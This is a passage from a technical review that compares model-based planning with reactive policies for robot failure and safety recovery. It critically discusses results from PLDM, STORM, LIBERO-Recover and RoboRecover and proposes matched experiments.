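- The ellipsoids along the real path have to fit inside those that the planner used. This holds automatically for the cube and the rope, where the ellipsoid has a fixed shape.
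- The corrections have to work on the real dynamics as they do on the planner's linear approximation.

The first assumption is the weakest for recovery, because the calibration data come from expert runs and a recovery starts in states that experts seldom reach. The planner also chooses from many candidate actions, which favours those with misleading predictions. To limit this, the planner keeps the whole tube inside a second ellipsoid that contains 90% of the calibration states. However, the average of two real states can still lie inside that ellipsoid without matching any image.

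The theorem doesn't cover mistakes by the classifier, which is calibrated separately, or a whole episode, in which the robot makes many plans and the probabilities of failure add up. The calibration setting was 0.1 for the reaching and cube tasks and 0.4 for the rope. If these numbers refer to a whole plan, the guarantee for the rope is only 60%, and it is weaker still if they refer to single steps.

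The team tested the planner on 35 random start and goal pairs per task. In the cube task, the gripper had to stay below 9 cm, although the arm tended to lift the cube higher. In the rope task, two arms had to carry the rope over an obstacle. Each cell gives the share of runs that stayed safe, followed by the share that also reached the goal.

| Method | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with tubes | 94% / 94% | 100% / 89% |
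| Without tubes | 31% / 28% | 69% / 61% |
| Without tubes or familiarity limit | 25% / 22% | 78% / 69% |
| Latent safety filter | 0% / 0% | 37% / 37% |
| Adapted Latent Policy Barrier | 0% / 0% | 57% / 57% |
| Planner without constraints | 0% / 0% | 54% / 54% |

The planner without tubes used the same model and classifier, so the tubes account for most of the improvement. They made little difference in the reaching task, where the planner without tubes was also always safe. The limit on unfamiliar states alone did not consistently help. On the rope, the latent safety filter did worse than no protection, though the team used its own implementations of that method and of Latent Policy Barrier.

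The more cautious planner with tubes reached the goal in 31 of 35 rope runs, while the unconstrained planner reached it in all 35. The tubes added only 4% to 9% to the computing time, but each decision already took 0.36 seconds for the cube and 0.65 for the rope. The recordings have a frame every 0.05 seconds, so the planner is 7 to 13 times too slow to choose a new action for each frame. The tests on real arms used the planner without safety constraints.

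### Telling drift from a bad critic

When a planned recovery ends in a crash, the cause may be prediction drift, an error in the critic or a late alarm. Saved simulator states, which would allow a fair comparison of recovery methods, can also be used to tell these causes apart. Experimenters would save the state at every decision during the recovery, then run the whole chosen plan from each saved state without replanning. They would encode the real frames from these runs and score them with the same critic that scored the predictions.

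| Risk score on predicted states | Risk score on real states | Result of the plan | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Crash | Drift |
| Low | Low | Crash | The critic |
| High | High | Crash | A late alarm or a poor search |
| Low | Low | No crash | A later decision |

Suppose the critic assigns a total risk of 0.4 to the predicted states and 2.3 to the real ones. It rated the real frames as dangerous, so the prediction was at fault. To confirm this, the experimenters could plan again from the saved state, once with the simulator as the model and once with a reference critic. If only the first change lets the robot escape, drift caused the crash. If either change alone prevents the crash, both errors contributed to it. If neither does, the alarm probably came too late.

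Experimenters can use the same saved states to test for model exploitation by measuring the drift along the chosen plan and along random plans from the same start. If the average drift after ten steps is 0.3 for random plans and 1.0 for chosen ones, the search is selecting plans that the model predicts badly. Error rates from ordinary recordings would not show this.

Experimenters can't return a real robot to a saved state, but they can still measure drift. After an episode, they can run the model on the actions the robot took and compare each prediction with the encoded image from that moment. The 2019 study of multi-step models tested its predictions this way in a simulated lunar lander, always before training on the new episode. For recovery, the rollouts should start from the states where the alarm went off, and the error should be measured relative to the distance between safe and unsafe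 latent states. With a distance of 0.5, as in the earlier example, an error of 0.1 would be tolerable and an error of 0.6 would not. Wilcox and colleagues attributed LS3's failures at long horizons to model errors, and this measurement could test that explanation.

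## Which approach gets more from the same data?

The planner's dynamics model and the reactive policy both learn from recordings, and recordings of near-accidents are expensive to make, so it matters which approach gets more from the same data. Recovery RL's two recovery policies used the same offline data, but their different alarm settings make the comparison hard to interpret. Larger comparisons cover robots that must reach a goal or complete a manipulation task. They rarely include a forbidden state, so their results apply only partly to recovery.

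### Two kinds of recovery

Task-failure recovery starts after the robot has failed a step of its task. For example, if the gripper closes on air instead of on a carrot, the robot can open it and try again, and it has recovered if the carrot ends up on the plate. A safety critic or a latent safety filter triggers safety recovery, which has to start before a safety violation and succeeds only if the violation never happens.

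The difference matters because only task-failure recovery allows retries. Suppose each of a policy's attempts independently has a 50% chance of success. With four tries at the carrot, the policy succeeds at least once 94% of the time. If it has to steer away from a glass vase four times in one episode, it avoids breaking the vase only 6% of the time.

The usual scores also measure different things. Success rate measures only task completion, so a run counts as a success even if the robot knocks over a vase before putting a carrot on a plate. A robot that backs into a corner and stays there has a perfect safety record, although it never completes the task.

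### Six methods and 23 sets of recordings

In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared five model-free methods with a latent planner on recordings without rewards. All the tasks were simulated navigation with a point-shaped robot. The team generated 23 datasets that differed in size, quality and variety, and trained each method only on recordings.

Their planner, PLDM (planning with a latent dynamics model), has no decoder. The encoder and the dynamics model train together on predictions up to 16 steps ahead. To reach a goal, PLDM encodes an image of the goal and searches for the actions that minimize

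‖z_goal − ẑ₁‖ + ‖z_goal − ẑ₂‖ + … + ‖z_goal − ẑ_H‖

where ẑ₁, ẑ₂ and so on are the predicted latent states. The search samples 500 action sequences and averages them, giving more weight to those with a lower cost.

In the first environment, a wall with one door separates two rooms. The robot sees a top-down image of 64 by 64 pixels and has 200 steps to reach a point in the other room. The table gives average success rates over three training runs. The "good data" are 3 million transitions from recordings in which the robot keeps moving in roughly one direction, and it passes through the door in about 35% of these recordings. The last column shows results with the same number of transitions from recordings in which the robot never passes through the door.

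| Method | How it chooses an action | Good data | No recording crosses the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCBC | Copies recorded actions that led to the goal | 86.0% | 8.4% |
| CRL | Policy trained on how well an action fits a goal | 89.3% | 14.7% |
| GCIQL | Policy trained on the estimated value of actions | 93.6% | 22.0% |
| HIQL | One policy picks subgoals, another reaches them | 96.4% | 26.3% |
| HILP | Policy follows a direction in a learned space | 100% | 100% |
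| PLDM | Searches with the latent dynamics model | 79.6% | 34.4% |

With good data, the planner came last. Sobal and colleagues suggest that it benefits less from well-chosen movements because it learns only what each movement does. When the data had no door crossings, the planner came second, but its lead over HIQL was within the variation between runs. HILP, a model-free method, clearly did best in both columns. It learns a latent space in which the distance between two states matches the number of steps between them, and a policy that can move in any direction in that space.

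### Short, random and scarce recordings

Crossing from one bottom corner to the other takes about 90 steps. When the team cut the recordings to 16 steps, no recording covered the whole route, so a method had to combine what it had learned from at least six recordings. The first four methods in the table failed at this, while HILP still did well and PLDM kept part of its performance. Sobal and colleagues attribute the failures to the fact that these four methods take each practice goal from the same recording as the starting state, so with short recordings they never train on distant goals.

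Random movement causes the same problem. When the robot picks a new direction at every step, it stays within about 10 pixels of where it began, compared with 28 pixels in the good data. HILP and PLDM performed best on this data. PLDM also did best with small datasets, reaching nearly 50% success with a few thousand transitions, whereas HILP needed far more data than the other methods.

In the two-room environment, Sobal and colleagues tuned PLDM's learning rate and loss weights separately for different datasets but kept the other methods' settings fixed. Some of PLDM's advantage on small datasets may therefore come from this tuning.

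### Mazes that no recording shows

The second environment is a set of mazes on a 4-by-4 grid, where the robot controls its acceleration. Each dataset has one million transitions of random movement, spread over 5, 10, 20 or 40 layouts. The team tested the methods on 40 new layouts. PLDM did best, even with only five training layouts, and it kept working as the test mazes became less like the training ones, while the other methods got worse. All six methods could learn the task itself, succeeding in 97% to 100% of runs when trained and tested on a single maze.

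This is the strongest result for planning in the study. One possible reason is that the model only has to learn local facts, such as that a wall stops the robot, and the search combines them into a new route. By contrast, a policy has to choose the right movement directly from a picture of the whole unfamiliar maze.

PLDM's result in the mazes may reflect its network design as well as planning. Its latent state keeps the layout of the image as a 26 by 26 grid of cells, and its dynamics model applies the same small filters everywhere, so a rule learned at one wall applies at every wall. Sobal and colleagues don't say whether the other methods used the same encoder in the mazes.

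### The one test of avoiding a state

In another test in the two rooms, a second agent chased the robot for 100 steps, and the robot failed if the chaser came within 1.4 pixels. Without retraining anything, Sobal and colleagues gave PLDM the chaser's position as the goal and reversed the sign of the cost, so that the planner moved away from the chaser. They reversed HILP's direction in the same way. PLDM escaped more often than HILP and kept a larger distance from the chaser. The team left out the other four methods because they can only be given a state to reach.

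The task resembles safety recovery, but PLDM's cost has no term for the forbidden distance. If latent distances match pixel distances and the robot is in a corner 4 pixels from the chaser, staying there for six steps gives a total distance of 6 · 4 = 24. Slipping past the chaser into the open room might give 3 + 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 9 = 28. The planner would choose the second plan, although it passes within 1 pixel of the chaser, which counts as a failure. A planner for safety recovery would need a constraint or a safety critic to reject that plan.

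The test also put the model-free side at a disadvantage because HILP's policy had not been trained to avoid anything, whereas a reactive recovery policy like Recovery RL's is trained to lower risk. The chase therefore shows that a planner can take on a new objective without retraining, but not that it would avoid danger better than a policy trained to do so.

### What carries over to safety recovery

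The finding on short recordings probably applies least to recovery policies. The goal-reaching policies failed because they had never been trained on distant goals, but a recovery policy has no goal to reach and only has to get out of danger within a few steps. A recording of 16 steps can easily contain both the approach to an obstacle and the collision.

The finding on new layouts is more relevant, since a robot often meets obstacles in new places. But PLDM scores plans by the distance between two encoded images, so it doesn't need to estimate danger. A recovery planner uses a safety critic to estimate danger, and the critic may not be accurate in an unfamiliar maze. A classifier that only detects contact might transfer better, because a robot touching a wall looks much the same in any maze.

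The finding on small datasets supports the earlier argument that a dynamics model can learn from uneventful movements. It doesn't show how many violations the recordings need to contain, because there were none. In the two-room environment, a robot that runs into a wall just stops, and the success rate doesn't measure how often that happened.

Sobal and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to physical robots. One reason is that PLDM is slow. With a very simple robot, it took 13.4 seconds to evaluate a 200-step episode, compared with 0.12 seconds for GCIQL. PLDM therefore needed about 67 milliseconds per step, as long as the arm in the open-bag experiment had for a whole decision.

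### Adding a search to a reactive policy

Manipulation is harder to predict than navigation, and the comparisons for it are less strict. *STORM* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests what search adds to an existing reactive policy. It starts from CogACT, a vision-language-action policy, which is a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements.

STORM uses CogACT, unchanged, to propose eight candidate movements. A video model then predicts the images that would follow a movement and estimates the reward. Monte Carlo tree search, which favors the more promising branches, runs eight simulations up to three decisions deep, and the robot executes the movement the search tried most often. With only eight simulations, the search can't both try all eight candidates and look further ahead along a few of them.

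The team tested both systems on four tasks in a simulator, with 24 variations of each.

| Task | CogACT alone | STORM |
|---|---|---|
| Put spoon on towel | 75.0% | 79.2% |
| Put carrot on plate | 45.9% | 50.0% |
| Stack green block on yellow block | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Put eggplant in basket | 58.3% | 62.5% |
| Average | 47.9% | 51.0% |

The 3.1-point gain that Lin and colleagues report amounts to 49 successes in 96 runs instead of 46, or one extra success in each of three tasks, with 24 variations per task. If the runs were independent, the standard error of such a difference would be about 7 points, so chance could easily explain the gain, which they present as strong evidence that foresight beats reacting.

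They also describe one case of recovery from task failure. In the carrot task, CogACT missed the carrot twice and then kept repeating the same movement. STORM failed the same first attempts but then found a different movement and put the carrot on the plate. Its search had also selected the failed grasps, so the video model had not predicted that they would miss. The planner helped by trying something else afterwards, which is no use if the first mistake breaks something.

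STORM and CogACT also weren't trained on the same data. STORM contains CogACT, and Lin and colleagues trained STORM's video model further on a large set of robot recordings. The search can't find an action that works if CogACT proposes none. They also say that the computation the video model needs limits the search, and that the model's predictions can be too imprecise for delicate manipulation. They give this imprecision as the likely reason STORM did no better at stacking blocks.

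### Continuing after a failed step

Two benchmarks from 2026 start robots in the middle of a failure. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Recover*, ran six robot policies on 130 simulated household tasks and collected 2,178 states in which something had gone wrong. They sorted these by what the robot has to do next:

1. Retry the same action, for example after a missed grasp.
2. Adapt the action, because the object has moved slightly.
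3. Restore the object first, for example by setting a fallen bowl upright.
4. Clear an obstruction that the failure created elsewhere in the scene.

For each run, the team restores the recorded state, shifts the objects by up to 2 cm and lets the policy continue for up to 520 steps. They do ten runs per state, half of which start with the gripper closed.

Liu and colleagues trained six policies on the same 6,193 demonstrations. Four are ordinary vision-language-action policies. The other two, Wan2-Policy and Cosmos-Predict2-Policy, are world-action models, which build on a network trained to predict video. Their paper gives separate success rates for four groups of tasks, and the table below shows each policy's simple average across the four groups.

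| Policy | World-action model? | Retry | Adapt | Restore object | Clear obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | No | 48.4% | 26.4% | 14.2% | 5.1% |
| π0 | No | 46.8% | 23.9% | 13.6% | 4.3% |
| π0-Fast | No | 40.0% | 22.9% | 16.0% | 3.9% |
| GR00T-N1.5 | No | 30.4% | 25.6% | 15.3% | 1.3% |
| Wan2-Policy | Yes | 17.8% | 16.3% | 12.5% | 3.8% |
| Cosmos-Predict2-Policy | Yes | 15.2% | 14.8% | 9.9% | 0.0% |

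The world-action models did clearly worse at retrying and adapting. In the two harder groups, all six policies usually failed, and the differences between them were small. The first two rows may contain a copying error, because OpenVLA-OFT and π0 have identical scores in 7 of the 16 underlying results, which is unlikely for two different policies.

Liu and colleagues point out that the world-action models recovered more consistently, scoring 0.87 and 0.88 on a measure defined as 1 minus the standard deviation of success rates across tasks. A policy that never recovers scores a perfect 1 on this measure, while one that recovers in 80% of runs on one task and 20% on another scores 0.7. Low success rates can therefore explain much of the consistency, and Liu and colleagues warn about this in the appendix.

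The policies were trained on the same demonstrations, but the comparison isn't fully matched because they have different pretrained parts and trained for different lengths of time. Based on steps and batch size, π0 processed 1.6 million training samples per GPU and Cosmos-Predict2-Policy processed 400,000. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the world-action models received the robot's joint and gripper state, which would help a policy detect an empty gripper.

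Both of these models output movements directly instead of planning, and the paper describes no search over predicted futures. The results therefore suggest that including video prediction in a policy's training isn't enough to make the policy good at recovery.

Policies recovered better with more frequent feedback. Each policy normally outputs eight movements, which the robot carries out before the policy receives a new image. Recovery got worse as the team raised this number from 4 to 32. At 20 movements per second, a robot that executes 32 movements acts for 1.6 seconds without a new image. Extra data helped only a little. The team added 3,184 recoveries recorded by people to the training data of two policies. GR00T's average recovery rate rose from 17.8% to 21.2%, but its success rate on ordinary tasks barely changed (86.5% to 87.2%).

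### When another policy made the mistake

*RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result for world-action models. Its benchmark has 1,000 failure scenarios in each of two simulators, RoboTwin and LIBERO, and reserves 200 from each for testing. The simulator recreates a failure by replaying the recorded actions that led to it, and the policy under test then tries to finish the original task.

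The RoboTwin test scenarios all come from failed runs of four vision-language-action policies. Failures are rarer in LIBERO, so most of its scenarios come from runs in which the team added random errors to the movements, and people produced some by hand. The table gives success rates from the normal starting position and from the failure.

| Simulator | Policy | World-action model? | Normal start | After a failure |
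|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin | X-VLA | No | 54.3% | 49.8% |
| RoboTwin | LingBot-VLA | No | 64.3% | 43.2% |
| RoboTwin | SmolVLA | No | 42.7% | 33.0% |
| RoboTwin | π0.5 | No | 34.5% | 32.6% |
| RoboTwin | Fast-WAM | Yes | 81.0% | 49.3% |
| RoboTwin | LingBot-VA | Yes | 83.8% | 59.5% |
| LIBERO | π0 | No | 85.2% | 37.8% |
| LIBERO | π0.5 | No | 94.2% | 64.4% |
| LIBERO | Being-H0.5 | No | 91.7% | 46.8% |
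| LIBERO | UnifoLM | No | 98.8% | 48.0% |
| LIBERO | Cosmos-Policy | Yes | 97.8% | 52.1% |
| LIBERO | Fast-WAM | Yes | 96.8% | 54.0% |

π0.5, a policy without a world model, recovered best in LIBERO but came last in RoboTwin, where a world-action model recovered best. A policy's training for a particular simulator therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether it learned to predict the future.

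The RoboTwin scenarios also favour the world-action models, because they all start from other policies' failures. A policy that has just failed tends to fail again from the same state. The four source policies recovered from only 15% to 20% of their own failures, while the best other policy recovered from 58% to 70% of them. Without the 24 scenarios that X-VLA caused, its recovery rate rises to 54%, compared with 60% for LingBot-VA and 51% for Fast-WAM on the same 176 scenarios. LingBot-VA's lead over X-VLA shrinks from 9.7 points to 6, and Fast-WAM falls behind X-VLA. The team also used the four source policies to screen out scenarios that were too easy or too hard for them, which may have favoured the two world-action models.

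These figures support a separate recovery controller for task failures, whether model-based or model-free. Li, Zhao and colleagues built one in LIBERO by training a copy of π0.5 on successful recoveries by other policies. The copy took over for 30 steps and then returned control, which raised the recovery rate from 64.4% to 71.2%. With a monitor controlling when to switch, the rate was 75.5%.

The arrangement looks like Recovery RL's, but the monitor learned to raise an alarm on images taken at or after the failure. A safety monitor trained this way would raise its alarm when, for example, a vase was already falling. The benchmark also leaves out natural failures that caused irreversible damage, the kind safety recovery is meant to prevent, because no policy could complete the task after them.

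### Which recordings favour which approach

The evidence is uneven, and most of it concerns reaching goals or finishing tasks.

| Recordings | Better approach | How firm is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Few layouts, with new ones at test time | Planning | A clear gap over three training runs, but only in one kind of simulated maze |
| A few thousand transitions | Planning | One simulated task, with more tuning for the planner |
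| Random or failed movements | Planning, or a model-free method like HILP | Two rooms for random movements; failed attempts also improved Latent Policy Barrier's dynamics model but harmed its policy |
| Plentiful, varied recordings of the same setting | Reactive | All five model-free methods beat the planner in the two rooms, but in a single maze they were about equal |
| Demonstrations of successful recoveries | Reactive | A reactive policy trained on 120 of them had fewer failures than a planner in four simulated tasks, but the planner didn't use them |

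Only the last row comes from a test of safety recovery, and that robot didn't learn from images, so the table offers only plausible predictions for a robot that sees only images. A new recovery system often starts with little data and few successful escapes, as in the first three rows, which is a reason to try planning first. But if the robot will work at one fixed station and people can demonstrate escapes there, a reactive policy may be the better choice.

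### The missing matched experiment

None of these four studies trains a reactive recovery policy and a latent planner on the same images and then counts constraint violations. Sobal and colleagues have released their code and data, so their mazes would be a cheap place to do it:

1. Count any contact with a wall as a violation that ends the episode.
2. Record random driving, and vary the number of transitions, the number of layouts and the share of recordings that end in contact, one at a time.
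3. For each dataset, train both recovery methods, then run the same-start comparison proposed earlier for testing critic errors, this time in new mazes.

A second version of the planner should use the simulator's contact test instead of the critic. If that version beats the reactive policy in new mazes but the version with the critic doesn't, the dynamics model has generalized and the critic hasn't. If neither version beats the reactive policy, PLDM's advantage at finding routes doesn't extend to escaping from danger.

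The test would need more runs than the original study. Sobal and colleagues ran one trial in each of 40 new mazes, which gives a standard error of up to 8 percentage points for each trained method. Using 25 starting states per maze would give 1,000 trials, although trials in the same maze are not fully independent.

Mazes contain no objects that tip or fall, so a manipulation test would have to follow. RoboRecover's scenarios could supply the starting states, because the simulator can stop replaying the recorded actions before the failure. Li, Zhao and colleagues restarted π0.5 from 30 steps earlier, which raised its task completion rate from 64.4% to 74.0%. They scored only whether the robot finished the task. A safety test would also need to count how often each recovery method prevents specific violations, such as a toppled bottle.
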